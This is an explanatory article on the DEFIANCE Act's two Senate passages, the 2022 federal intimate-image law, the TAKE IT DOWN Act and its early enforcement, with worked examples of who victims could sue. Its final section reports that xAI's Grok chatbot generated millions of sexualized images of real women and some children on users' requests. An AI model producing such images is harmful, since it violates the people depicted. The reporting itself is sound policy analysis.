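# The DEFIANCE Act and Its Two Passages Through the Senate

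## The gap in federal law and the first Senate passage, 2022–2024

The DEFIANCE Act is a bill in the U.S. Congress that would let people sue in federal court over sexual deepfakes, which are realistic images or videos, made or altered by software, that falsely show a real person nude or in sexual conduct. The name stands for Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits. As of December 2026, the bill is not law. The Senate passed the current version on January 13, 2026, and WTFVote's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill-tracking page, lists it as "held at the desk", meaning the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. The bill lapses if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. An earlier version lapsed the same way two years before.

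### What the 2022 law covered

Congress had already given victims of leaked real images a way to sue. In March 2022 it renewed the Violence Against Women Act as part of a large spending law. One section of the renewal (15 U.S.C. 6851, "the 2022 law") created a federal civil action, which lets people sue for money or a court order when someone else discloses their intimate images without consent. In the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, the attorney Victoria Killion described it as the first federal law aimed at this conduct for both adults and children. Nearly every state already had some law against it, but most treated it as a crime, and only some also let the victim sue. Before the 2022 law, victims who wanted to sue in federal court sometimes had to use a law written for another purpose.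 In 2018 a California woman won $6.4 million from an ex-boyfriend by suing for copyright infringement.

Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, the plaintiff must show that the defendant disclosed an intimate image of the plaintiff, that the disclosure involved interstate commerce (posting online is enough), and that the defendant knew the plaintiff had not consented or recklessly disregarded an obvious risk of this. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one person, does not count as consent to its distribution. A winning plaintiff can recover either actual losses or liquidated damages of $150,000, which the statute fixes so that the plaintiff need not prove the size of the loss, plus legal costs. The court can also order the defendant to stop displaying the image. The law exempts most commercial pornography, good-faith disclosures to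 police or doctors, and matters of public concern.

The 2022 law does not mention deepfakes, and its wording fits them badly. It defines a "depicted individual" as someone "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the image, but in a typical face swap the naked body belongs to someone else or to no real person. A plaintiff could answer that a face is part of a body, and the same definition allows identification by face or likeness. But an "intimate visual depiction" has to show, for instance, the uncovered genitals of an identifiable individual, and the genitals in a deepfake are not the plaintiff's. Killion's briefing treated deepfakes as a subject lawmakers might take up later, drawing on the court cases about real images. The law also covers only disclosure, so it does not reach someone who makes a fake and keeps it, or who asks another person to make one.

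For real images, the law works at least in the sense that plaintiffs win. One contested case was *Aaron v. Ferrell*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama. The plaintiff had sent a private video to a partner. Another woman involved with the same man allegedly took it from his phone and posted it in a Facebook group chat, which she denied. The friend who saw the post offered no screenshots, so the outcome depended on which witnesses the magistrate judge believed. In July 2025 the judge found for the plaintiff and rejected the argument that she had never told her partner to keep the video private, writing that "the court will not imply consent from silence". The plaintiff had given up any claim to actual damages and asked instead for the flat $150,000 in liquidated damages, which exist for such cases.

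Other defendants never put up a defense, and plaintiffs who win may be unable to collect. A week before the Alabama ruling, a federal judge awarded $8.7 million to a New Jersey woman over nude photos that a Philadelphia man had allegedly taken from her phone and posted with her identifying information on sites including 4chan. Her lawyers believe it is the largest judgment under the 2022 law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.J. woman awarded $8.7 million* (2025). The man did not respond to the complaint, and she has little hope of collecting. The total includes $5 million in punitive damages, which the 2022 law does not mention. In *S.S. v. Collins*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey likewise entered judgment against an absent defendant and left the amount for a later hearing. *Pro Bono Litigators Secure Precedent Setting Victory* (2025), by the law firm Latham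 & Watkins, describes an April 2025 verdict in a case about a man who sent a former partner's explicit photos to her family and co-workers and built nine websites to publish them. The claims in that case were brought under both the federal law and a Texas law.

The pictures in the Alabama, Philadelphia and Texas-law cases were all genuine, so those courts had no reason to decide whether the law covers a fake.

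In an early suit over faked images, the family of a 15-year-old girl in Westfield, New Jersey, went to federal court in late January 2024 over nudes that a boy had allegedly made of her with AI and shared. WPG Talk Radio's *NJ teen victim of AI nudes sues student accused of spreading them* reported that police had confirmed there would be no criminal charges and that the family wanted $150,000 for each image. The girl was also seeking punitive damages, according to *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation* (Moen, 2024). Shane Vogt, who represents a New Jersey teenager in what appears to be the same case, has since argued that the supposed gap in the law was smaller than officials thought. In Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, he recalled hearing that current laws did not cover AI nudes, then researching the question and finding viable claims, particularly under federal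 statutes.

The claims Vogt described suggest that victims already had some legal recourse, but they don't settle whether adults had enough, because some of the claims were under federal child pornography law. The claims were also hard to pursue. People who had reason to fear a criminal case invoked their Fifth Amendment right to stay silent, and Vogt found it extremely difficult to get information from anybody.

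### The Swift images and the first bill

In the same weeks, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across 4chan and X. One post reportedly drew more than 47 million views before it came down, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for two days. On January 30, 2024, Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the DEFIANCE Act as S. 3696. Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, joined as a sponsor, along with Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, a one-page summary from Durbin's office, used the Swift images as its main example. The images clearly helped make the case for the bill, but it is less certain that they prompted its drafting, because the bill was introduced only days after they spread.

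Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced an identical bill in the House in March with four Republican and four Democratic cosponsors. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024) dates the introduction to March 7, while LegiScan's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), which follows the official record, gives March 6. Ocasio-Cortez had seen sexual deepfakes of herself and called deepfakes a way of "digitizing violent humiliation". She described "a shock to seeing images of yourself that someone could think are real". The experience brought back earlier trauma and stayed in her thoughts.

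The sponsors backed the bill with a small set of numbers, which they repeated through the spring and summer. The fullest version is in a June 2024 press release, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Republican Blocks Durbin's Attempt to Tackle Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfakes*:

- A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfake videos were nonconsensual pornography.
- The number of such videos online had grown ninefold since 2019, and people had viewed them almost 4 billion times.
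- Monthly traffic to the top 20 deepfake sites had risen by 285% between July 2020 and July 2023, which is to say it had almost quadrupled.
- Search engines had sent 25.2 million visits to the five most popular sites in July 2023 alone.

The committee's release named neither the 2019 study nor the "one researcher" it credited with the remaining figures, so readers could not easily check them. The 96% figure was also five years old when Ocasio-Cortez's announcement used it to describe videos "circulating online" in 2024. It was probably still close, since *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence* (Rosen, 2025) cites a 2023 survey that put the share at 98%. The share of videos doesn't measure how many people they harmed, and for that Durbin relied on cases. In March 2024, at least 22 students at one Illinois high school learned that they appeared in deepfakes, including a prom photo from which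 someone had digitally removed two girls' clothes.

Durbin also overstated the gap when he told the Senate that victims "have no legal remedy". Virginia had passed a law against sexual deepfakes in 2019, and by Rosen's count about thirty states had one by 2025. But victims lacked a clear federal claim, and the remaining twenty or so states had no deepfake statute.

### Lummis's objection

The bill sat in Durbin's own committee until June, when he tried to pass it by unanimous consent. Before a Senate vote, a bill ordinarily goes through a committee and then a debate that opponents can prolong for days. Under unanimous consent, a senator asks the chamber to treat the remaining steps as done, and the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects. If no senator present objects, the bill passes immediately without a recorded vote. A single objection defeats the request.

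Durbin's request of June 12, which the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024) prints in full, combined every step needed to pass the bill. The Senate would take the bill from the Judiciary Committee, consider it immediately, replace its text with a substitute, and treat it as read a third time and passed. The request would also dispose of any motion to reconsider, so that senators could not reopen the matter.

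Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. Lummis supported the bill's aim but called it "overly broad in scope", with expansive definitions and sweeping liability. Lummis worried mainly that it would extend liability to platforms that might host a deepfake without knowing it, forcing them to police their users' posts constantly, and that even services that made an honest effort to remove such material could be overwhelmed by frivolous lawsuits. Lummis preferred a law confined to publishers and knowing distributors, and pointed to "the Cruz-Klobuchar bill" as an existing example. That was presumably the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, sponsored with Klobuchar, who also backed the DEFIANCE Act. The Lobby News' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024) dates that bill to June 18, six days after the exchange.

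Durbin replied that both complaints misread the bill. He said there was "no liability under this proposed law for tech platforms" and that defendants would be liable only if they knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the person shown had not consented.

Durbin had the stronger argument about unknowing hosts. The bill as introduced, printed in the Congressional Record (2024) for January 30, required that a defendant "knowingly disclosed" a forgery, in addition to the test about consent. A service unaware that it was hosting a deepfake would not meet that condition. The bill gave less support to the claim that platforms faced no liability at all, because it did not exempt them. It allowed suits against "any person", and the 2022 law it amended defines "disclose" to include making something accessible, which is roughly what a host does.

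A different statute protected platforms: Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Killion had analyzed this question for the 2022 law, which also does not mention Section 230. She thought it more likely that the two laws coexist, so that a victim could sue the person who created an image but generally not the site where a user posted it. A court could conceivably decide instead that the newer, more specific law overrode Section 230. Durbin was therefore probably right about the result, but Lummis could fairly have asked for a sentence in the bill that guaranteed it.

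Before the objection, Durbin addressed the First Amendment by quoting the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that endorsed the bill as "a narrowly-tailored solution". The First Amendment did not come up in the objection.

### The text that passed in July

Six weeks later the sponsors had a new text, amendment 3049. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, proposed it on July 23 on behalf of Durbin and six other senators (Congressional Record, 2024). It was a substitute, meaning that it replaced the bill's entire text, and it made more changes than the unchanged title suggests. The right-hand column below follows the official text as passed, the U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024).

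| | Introduced January 30 | Passed July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about harm to victims | None | Nine |
| Making a forgery, with no intent to share it | Liable if the maker knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the lack of consent | The maker must also have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the person was harmed or was reasonably likely to be |
| Labels such as "fake" | No defense | No defense, and neither is the context or setting |
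| Liquidated damages | $150,000 | $150,000, or $250,000 where the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment |
| Actual damages | The plaintiff's losses | The plaintiff's losses plus the defendant's profits |
| Punitive damages | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Court orders | Stop displaying or disclosing | Also delete or destroy |

Only one of these changes clearly narrows the bill. Under the January text, a person who made a deepfake and showed it to nobody would have been liable on proof about consent alone. The July text would also have required proof about harm and what the maker knew of it. This was a sensible concession to people worried about the bill's breadth, since the case for liability is weakest for private creation. Most of the other changes favor plaintiffs. For example, a plaintiff claiming the defendant's profits would have had to prove only gross revenue,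 leaving the defendant to prove expenses.

Both texts let victims sue people who solicited a forgery, or who possessed one intending to disclose it. Victims had ten years to file from the date they discovered the violation or turned eighteen, whichever came later, and courts could keep a plaintiff's name and the images confidential. Both texts also corrected a drafting error in the 2022 law, which had placed "sexually explicit conduct" in a list about bodily fluids.

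Both versions kept the awkward phrase about a body appearing in the image. The drafters changed "depicted individual" to "identifiable individual" but otherwise left that definition unchanged. They addressed the doubt by defining a "digital forgery" ("intimate digital forgery" in the current bill) and creating a separate right to sue over one. A defendant might still have based an argument on the old wording, but a court would probably not have accepted it, because the new right's only purpose was to cover forgeries.

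The July text neither exempts platforms nor mentions Section 230, so it did not address Lummis's central complaint. Durbin's June request had already included a substitute under the same "Durbin-Grassley" name that Schumer used in July, so the July substitute can't be explained simply as a concession to end the objection.

### Passage by voice vote, and the lapse

On the evening of July 23, 2024, Schumer asked the Senate for consent to take the bill from the committee and consider it, and nobody objected. The Senate agreed to the substitute in the same way. Schumer then said he knew of "no further debate", the presiding officer put the bill to a vote, and it passed. The Congressional Record's *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024) covers these steps in about a page.

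The official status record on GovInfo (2024), the federal government's publishing site, has separate entries for the Senate taking up the bill by unanimous consent and passing it by voice vote. In a voice vote, senators call out yes or no together, and the clerk records no names. Durbin's committee announced that the Senate had "unanimously passed" the bill, which is accurate only in the sense that nobody objected. Most senators were probably not in the room. In a speech two days later, printed in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), Schumer remarked that the bill had passed late on Tuesday night "after most were gone".

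It is unclear why Lummis let the bill through. The Record has no statement from Lummis that day, and Durbin's announcement did not mention the earlier objection. The list of supporters in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Applauds Senate Passage Of His Bipartisan Bill* includes technology trade groups that the committee had not named in June, among them the Software & Information Industry Association and ACT | The App Association. If the industry was satisfied, there would have been much less reason to object on its behalf. But the June list ended with "and others", so the groups may already have supported the bill by then, and no evidence links their support to Lummis's decision.

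The House received the bill on the afternoon of July 24 and seven minutes later recorded it as held at the desk. House leaders could then have brought it to the floor without waiting for a committee, but they had no deadline to do so. Schumer urged the House to "move quickly". The House took no further action on the Senate bill, and Ocasio-Cortez's version never left the House Judiciary Committee. The official record gives no reason, and neither the sponsors' releases nor the floor speeches quote one from House leaders. Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in early January 2025. AGORA's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, now marks the Senate bill as defunct.

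## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the bill's return, 2025–2026

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Lummis had apparently presented as the better model, also lapsed in January 2025. Its sponsors reintroduced it within weeks, and it was law by May. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or forged, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. It gives victims no right to sue, so the sponsors of the DEFIANCE Act still had a reason to try again.

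### How the Act passed

Cruz proposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act after a 2023 case in Aledo, Texas. A student had taken ordinary photos of classmates, used software to make the girls look nude, and posted the images on Snapchat from an anonymous account. Months later Cruz contacted Snapchat, and the company removed the pictures within an hour. Cruz argued that victims should not need a call from a senator to get such pictures removed.

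The TAKE IT DOWN Act had more trouble in the Senate than the DEFIANCE Act did. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, blocked a request for unanimous consent in September 2024. Beck, in *The Rabbit Hole*, a series by the news site Court Watch, attributes his objection to vague language and potentially overbroad criminal penalties. Booker then negotiated changes, including clearer language on which sites had to accept removal requests, and became a cosponsor. The Senate passed the bill that December. In the House, it became part of a government funding package that collapsed, and the slimmer replacement left it out.

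Cruz reintroduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act on January 16, 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on February 13, the House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

Beck credits the speed to anger in both parties over "nudify" tools, which turn a clothed photo into a fake nude, and to testimony from young victims and their families. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, give much of the credit to Melania Trump, who took up the bill as part of her campaign against online bullying. Her husband chose the leaders of both agencies, so their praise is weak evidence of her influence. The Senate had already passed the bill once, before the Trumps returned to the White House, so her support probably mattered more in the House.

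### The crime

To convict someone over a sexual deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish it. Under Public Law 119-12, the Act as signed, they must also prove four other things:

- The person shown did not consent to its publication.
- That person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
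- The defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

For a genuine image, prosecutors must replace the first of these requirements with proof that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The Act leaves child pornography to older laws with heavier penalties.

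The maximum sentence for publishing an image is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximums, while threatening to publish a forged one carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. The court must also order anyone convicted of publishing an image to pay the victim restitution and forfeit any proceeds.

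The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's term for an online service covers most applications and websites. But the offense requires publication or a threat to publish, so someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it private, or merely asks for one, commits no crime under the Act. The 2022 law left the same two gaps.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's drafters fixed most of the older law's trouble with face swaps. They borrowed its definition of an intimate image but required only that the person shown be someone "who appears in whole or in part", without mentioning a body, and they explicitly covered digital forgeries. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image, so a defendant might argue that a prominent "fake" label takes a picture outside that definition. The DEFIANCE Act's drafters had ruled out this argument in their own bill by providing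 that a label is no defense.

### The 48-hour rule

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host user posts, and to any site that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images as part of its business. It doesn't apply to email, internet access providers, or sites that mostly publish material they select themselves. A victim or someone acting for them sends a signed written request that identifies the image, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that the publication was nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies.

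Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, and the duty took effect on May 19, 2026. The FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. CyberScoop reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told companies in a letter that month to make requests easy to submit. According to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Reddit handled deepfakes in the same reporting process as real images, while Instagram put a small note at the bottom of a screen, with a link to a form outside the app.

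The TAKE IT DOWN Act puts a direct duty on platforms, although the duty begins only when a victim complains. The DEFIANCE Act never imposed such a duty, despite Lummis's worry about burdening platforms.

### Enforcement so far

The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came in April 2026, when James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nudes between December 2024 and June 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he made videos that showed one woman having sex with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He also made sexual videos using the faces of boys from his community.

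Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported that Strahler received a 15-year prison sentence on September 8. Its length is weak evidence of the Act's effect, since the sentence covers all of his offenses and the forgery charge, which concerned adults, carries at most two years. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*, Cruz called the law "instrumental" in making such offenders face criminal consequences. Prosecutors could have brought the other charges without it, but the Act added a charge for the publication itself, which mattered in a state with no deepfake law.

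Two cases in Brooklyn are a better test, because the defendants are charged only under the Act. In May 2026 prosecutors accused Cornelius Shannon, of New Jersey, of publishing at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women, with millions of views. They accused Arturo Hernandez, a 20-year-old from Texas, of publishing about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of them not public figures. One of his albums allegedly began with graduation pictures from a high school yearbook. Each man faces up to two years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*.

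In June 2026 the government also used the Act to seize two website domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had carried hundreds of thousands of deepfakes of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted American authorities to the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice.

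By July 2026, Beck had counted three people charged under the Act, very few for a law then fourteen months old. The count omits some federal deepfake cases. In June, a grand jury indicted Anthony Belford, a 21-year-old New Yorker, solely for cyberstalking after he allegedly posted AI-generated nudes of a victim repeatedly, according to the Justice Department's *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images* (2026). Cyberstalking generally carries up to five years in prison, which may be why prosecutors chose it.

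Beck concludes that the Act is useful against the most prolific and persistent offenders, but that its value is unclear in isolated cases, such as when an ex-boyfriend or classmate makes a few images of one person. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn these cases are increasingly hard to prosecute.

The FTC has mostly acted against platforms by sending letters. Ferguson reminded 15 large companies of the deadline, including Meta, TikTok and X. On May 19 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. Within days, the FTC (2026) warned 12 "nudify" sites that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no removal process. Making the images does not violate the Act, so the FTC could not object to the tools themselves. It also told the sites that the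 letter was not "a formal determination" of a violation.

In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours. The FTC had threatened legal action and fines in its warning letters, but none of these announcements reports that it has sued or fined a platform. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigned for the Act, says emphatically in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) that the government is enforcing it. That claim is fair for the law's criminal provisions but premature for its rules on platforms.

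### The objection to fast removal

Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had endorsed the DEFIANCE Act, objected more to the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule than to the criminal offense it created. They worried that the rule would encourage platforms to delete lawful images. A platform has two days to judge whether a request is honest, and it risks a large penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up. Deleting is the cautious choice because the Act shields platforms from liability for good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

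The Act also gives the person who posted the image no way to contest the removal, and it sets no penalty for a false request. U.S. copyright law has a similar takedown system with both safeguards, and people still abuse it. Someone could therefore use the Act against lawful pornography or a news photo. The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that Trump had talked of using the law himself. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group that supported the bill's aims, feared that platforms friendly with the administration would ignore real reports, while others would be overwhelmed by false ones.

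Supporters reply that delay harms victims, as in Aledo, where the pictures stayed up for months although Snapchat could remove them in an hour. They can also point to the signed statement of good faith and to the wording of the liability shield, which covers only removals where the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent. Large companies seem able to comply. Cindy Southworth, Meta's head of women's safety, told Indicator that Meta had done so for several months before the rule took effect.

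This is a good argument for the 48-hour deadline, but it does not address the complaint about appeals, because allowing people to contest a removal afterward would not have slowed it.

There is little evidence yet about who was right. The FTC's announcements give no figures for requests, removals or false reports. Its complaint site is for reporting images that platforms failed to remove and has no stated category for lawful images that they deleted, so the FTC's complaint data probably won't show whether over-removal is common.

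### The DEFIANCE Act returns

On May 21, 2025, two days after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Durbin and Graham reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act in the Senate. Ocasio-Cortez reintroduced it in the House, now with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, as the other lead sponsor. The sponsors call the two measures complementary, because each lets a different person act.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act: crime | TAKE IT DOWN Act: removal | DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) |
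|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Federal prosecutors | The victim makes a request, and the FTC enforces it | The victim |
| Against whom | The publisher of the image | The platform | The person who made, shared or requested the image |
| For which conduct | Publishing a real or forged image, or threatening to | Failing to remove an image within 48 hours | Making, sharing or requesting an intimate digital forgery |
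| With what result | Prison, a fine, and restitution after a conviction | Removal, with penalties for a platform that fails to comply | Money and court orders |

If a woman finds a deepfake of herself on a forum, the forum removes it the day after she asks, and prosecutors decline to bring a case, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives her no further remedy. She gets no restitution without a conviction, and the FTC has no case against a forum that complied. The man who made the image still has the file. He can email it to her employer, which the removal rule does not cover, or post it on another site, where she would have to request removal again. Under the DEFIANCE Act she could sue him for money and ask a court to order him to delete it, whatever the prosecutors decided. The family in Westfield was in roughly this position in 2024, when police confirmed that there would be no criminal charges.

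So the sponsors are right that the bill would fill a gap, but the Strahler case suggests how much it might leave unsolved. As Beck recounts, one of the women went to the local police, and Strahler admitted sending the messages. He was charged with a minor offense and ordered to stay away from her, but months passed before his federal arrest in June 2025. Meanwhile, she may have had a claim under the 2022 law over the genuine photos he had sent to her mother, but only a doubtful one over the fakes in the same messages. The DEFIANCE Act would have removed that doubt, but it might not have stopped him, since he went on to send images to one of her co-workers despite the protection order.

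She also needed the police to find out who was doing it. Strahler had been posing as a sympathetic friend and had offered to keep his phone on for her at all hours. A right to sue would most help a victim who knows the abuser's name and whose abuser has money. A victim targeted by an anonymous account would first have to identify its owner, and a private plaintiff has fewer ways to do that than the FBI, which allegedly traced Shannon by comparing a profile picture with motor vehicle records.

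## The second Senate passage and what the bill would let victims do, January 2026

After it was reintroduced in May 2025, the DEFIANCE Act remained in the Senate Judiciary Committee for almost eight months. A scandal over Grok then gave Durbin an opportunity to advance it. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, publicly answers requests from an account on X, the social network xAI also owns. In late December, users began asking it to alter photos of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. The requests multiplied after December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

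In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between December 31 and January 8, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the total, were sexualized images of women.

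The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample also included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, but the count is so small that sampling error alone could shift that estimate by about a fifth in either direction. The center's total is higher partly because it included men and children and counted underwear and swimwear as sexual. Neither method could establish whether the people shown had consented.

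Both estimates came out on January 22, after the Senate had acted on January 13. Durbin announced his plan that day in a statement to Axios (*Sen. Dick Durbin moves to fast-track AI deepfakes bill*) that tied the bill to the images on X, as did his floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). He then asked for unanimous consent twice, first to take the bill out of committee and then to pass it. Nobody objected, including Lummis, who had blocked his request in June 2024. The next day X stopped Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing, though the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress them, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

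### What counts as a forgery

In the text of S. 1837, the version that the Senate passed in January, an "intimate digital forgery" has three parts:

- It is an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person that falsely represents the person, or falsely represents whatever makes it intimate.
- Someone created it with software, AI or other technological means, which can include altering a real photo.
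- A reasonable person who viewed it as a whole could not distinguish it from an authentic picture of that individual.

The falsity requirement is new. The 2024 definition, as Rosen quotes it, depended only on how someone made the picture and whether it looked real, so a genuine nude photo with adjusted lighting might have counted as a forgery.

The word "indistinguishable" excludes cartoons, paintings and clumsy composites. Realistic pictures labeled as fake are still covered, because the bill keeps the 2024 rule that a label is no defense. Without that rule, a deepfake site could escape the law by printing "AI-generated" on every page.

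### Whom a victim could sue

The bill would let victims sue on three grounds. The first, which already exists in law, is disclosing a real intimate image. The second is knowingly disclosing a forgery, soliciting and receiving one, or making or possessing one with intent to disclose it. The third is knowingly making a forgery without any plan to share it. A victim suing on this third ground must also prove that the maker knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the harm or reasonable likelihood of harm to her.

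A victim suing on any of these grounds must show that she did not consent and that the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it. Consent must be affirmative, conscious, competent and voluntary, and free from force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion.

Suppose a student, Sam, uses an app to make a realistic fake nude of a classmate, Ana. He sends it to Ben, who had asked for it, and to Carl, who had not.

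Ana could sue Sam for making the picture with intent to disclose it and for disclosing it. She could sue Ben for soliciting and receiving it. Ben would struggle to argue that he thought Ana had agreed, since he asked for a fake nude of a classmate without checking with her. If Sam had ignored the request, Ben would not be liable, though the 2024 bill would have made him liable for the request alone.

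Ana has no claim against Carl for opening the message or leaving it on his phone. Since a court can order only a defendant to delete a forgery, she could not use the bill to make him erase his copy. She would have a claim if he forwarded the picture, or kept it intending to forward it. If he showed it to a teacher to report what Sam had done, the 2022 law's exceptions for good-faith reports and for helping the victim would protect him.

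If Sam had kept the picture to himself, Ana would have to prove the additional point about harm. She would also probably find out about the picture only by accident.

If Ana is a minor, a guardian, a relative or someone else the court finds suitable can sue for her. The bill sets no minimum age for defendants, so Sam and Ben could face the same six-figure claims as adults. This is slightly at odds with a concern about broad criminal penalties that a Senate Judiciary Committee aide described to Rosen, which was that children can easily use these tools without understanding the harm. The aide also said Durbin's office chose a civil bill because it would probably meet less resistance than a criminal one.

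The bill's main omission is threats. If Sam had threatened to release the picture unless Ana went out with him, no provision would have covered the threat itself. Durbin's office told Rosen that a threat proves intent to disclose, so the victim could sue over the making or possession of the image. That seems right when the image exists, but it doesn't help a victim whose abuser is bluffing. Rosen argues that even when the image exists, leaving threats out makes victims fight an unnecessary battle.

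### Money, court orders and time limits

A successful plaintiff could choose liquidated damages, which remain at the 2024 bill's $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The larger award is available even if someone else did these things, as long as the defendant's conduct directly caused them. Ana might get it, for example, if Sam's picture led other students to stalk her. The award is a fixed amount, although the Washington Times (2026) described it as "at least $150,000" and Aikey (2026), in the University of Cincinnati Law Review, as "up to $150,000". The bill does not specify whether the amount would be multiplied for several images or acts of sharing.

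The alternative is actual damages, which include any of the defendant's profits that come from the conduct and are not already reflected in the victim's losses. Suppose a man sells subscriptions to deepfakes he makes of actresses, and his site brings in $900,000. One of the actresses sues and shows that the videos lost her a $40,000 contract. She must prove that he made or disclosed the forgeries, that she did not consent, and that he knew this or was reckless about it. To establish his profits, she only has to prove the $900,000 in revenue, and he has to prove anything that would reduce that figure.

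| What the operator proves | Profit that counts | Total with her $40,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $900,000 | $940,000 |
| $300,000 in expenses | $600,000 | $640,000 |
| The expenses, and that 80% of the profit came from videos of other women | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| The expenses, and that 95% came from videos of other women | $30,000 | $70,000 |

If he could prove the figure in the last row, she would recover more by taking the $150,000. The rule matters because a site like this may keep poor accounts, or its owner may not want to show them to a judge, and under the bill missing records would hurt him rather than her.

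As in the 2024 bill, a plaintiff could get legal fees, punitive damages and an order to destroy the image in addition to either award, and the judge could issue a temporary order while the case continues. A victim could not collect again under this bill if the defendant already owes a judgment for the same conduct and image under a separate federal law for sexually exploited minors.

The judge decides whether to grant privacy protections such as a pseudonym, sealed documents and court custody of the images. Rosen proposes requiring judges to grant these requests unless they have a credible reason to refuse. This seems to be an improvement with little downside, since a victim has to decide whether to sue before she knows how the judge will rule.

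Victims would still have ten years to sue, counted from discovery or their eighteenth birthday, whichever is later. A victim who finds out at 15 would have until she turns 28, and one who finds out at 25 would have until she turns 35. The bill leaves state law in place, so a victim in a state with its own deepfake statute could use both laws, and states could pass stronger protections.

### Could victims sue over Grok's images?

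In January, Durbin told the Senate that if X and Grok were guilty of reckless misconduct, "they can be sued for it and held civilly liable". In June 2024, answering Lummis, he had said that the bill created no liability for tech platforms. The bill's text supports a position between these two statements.

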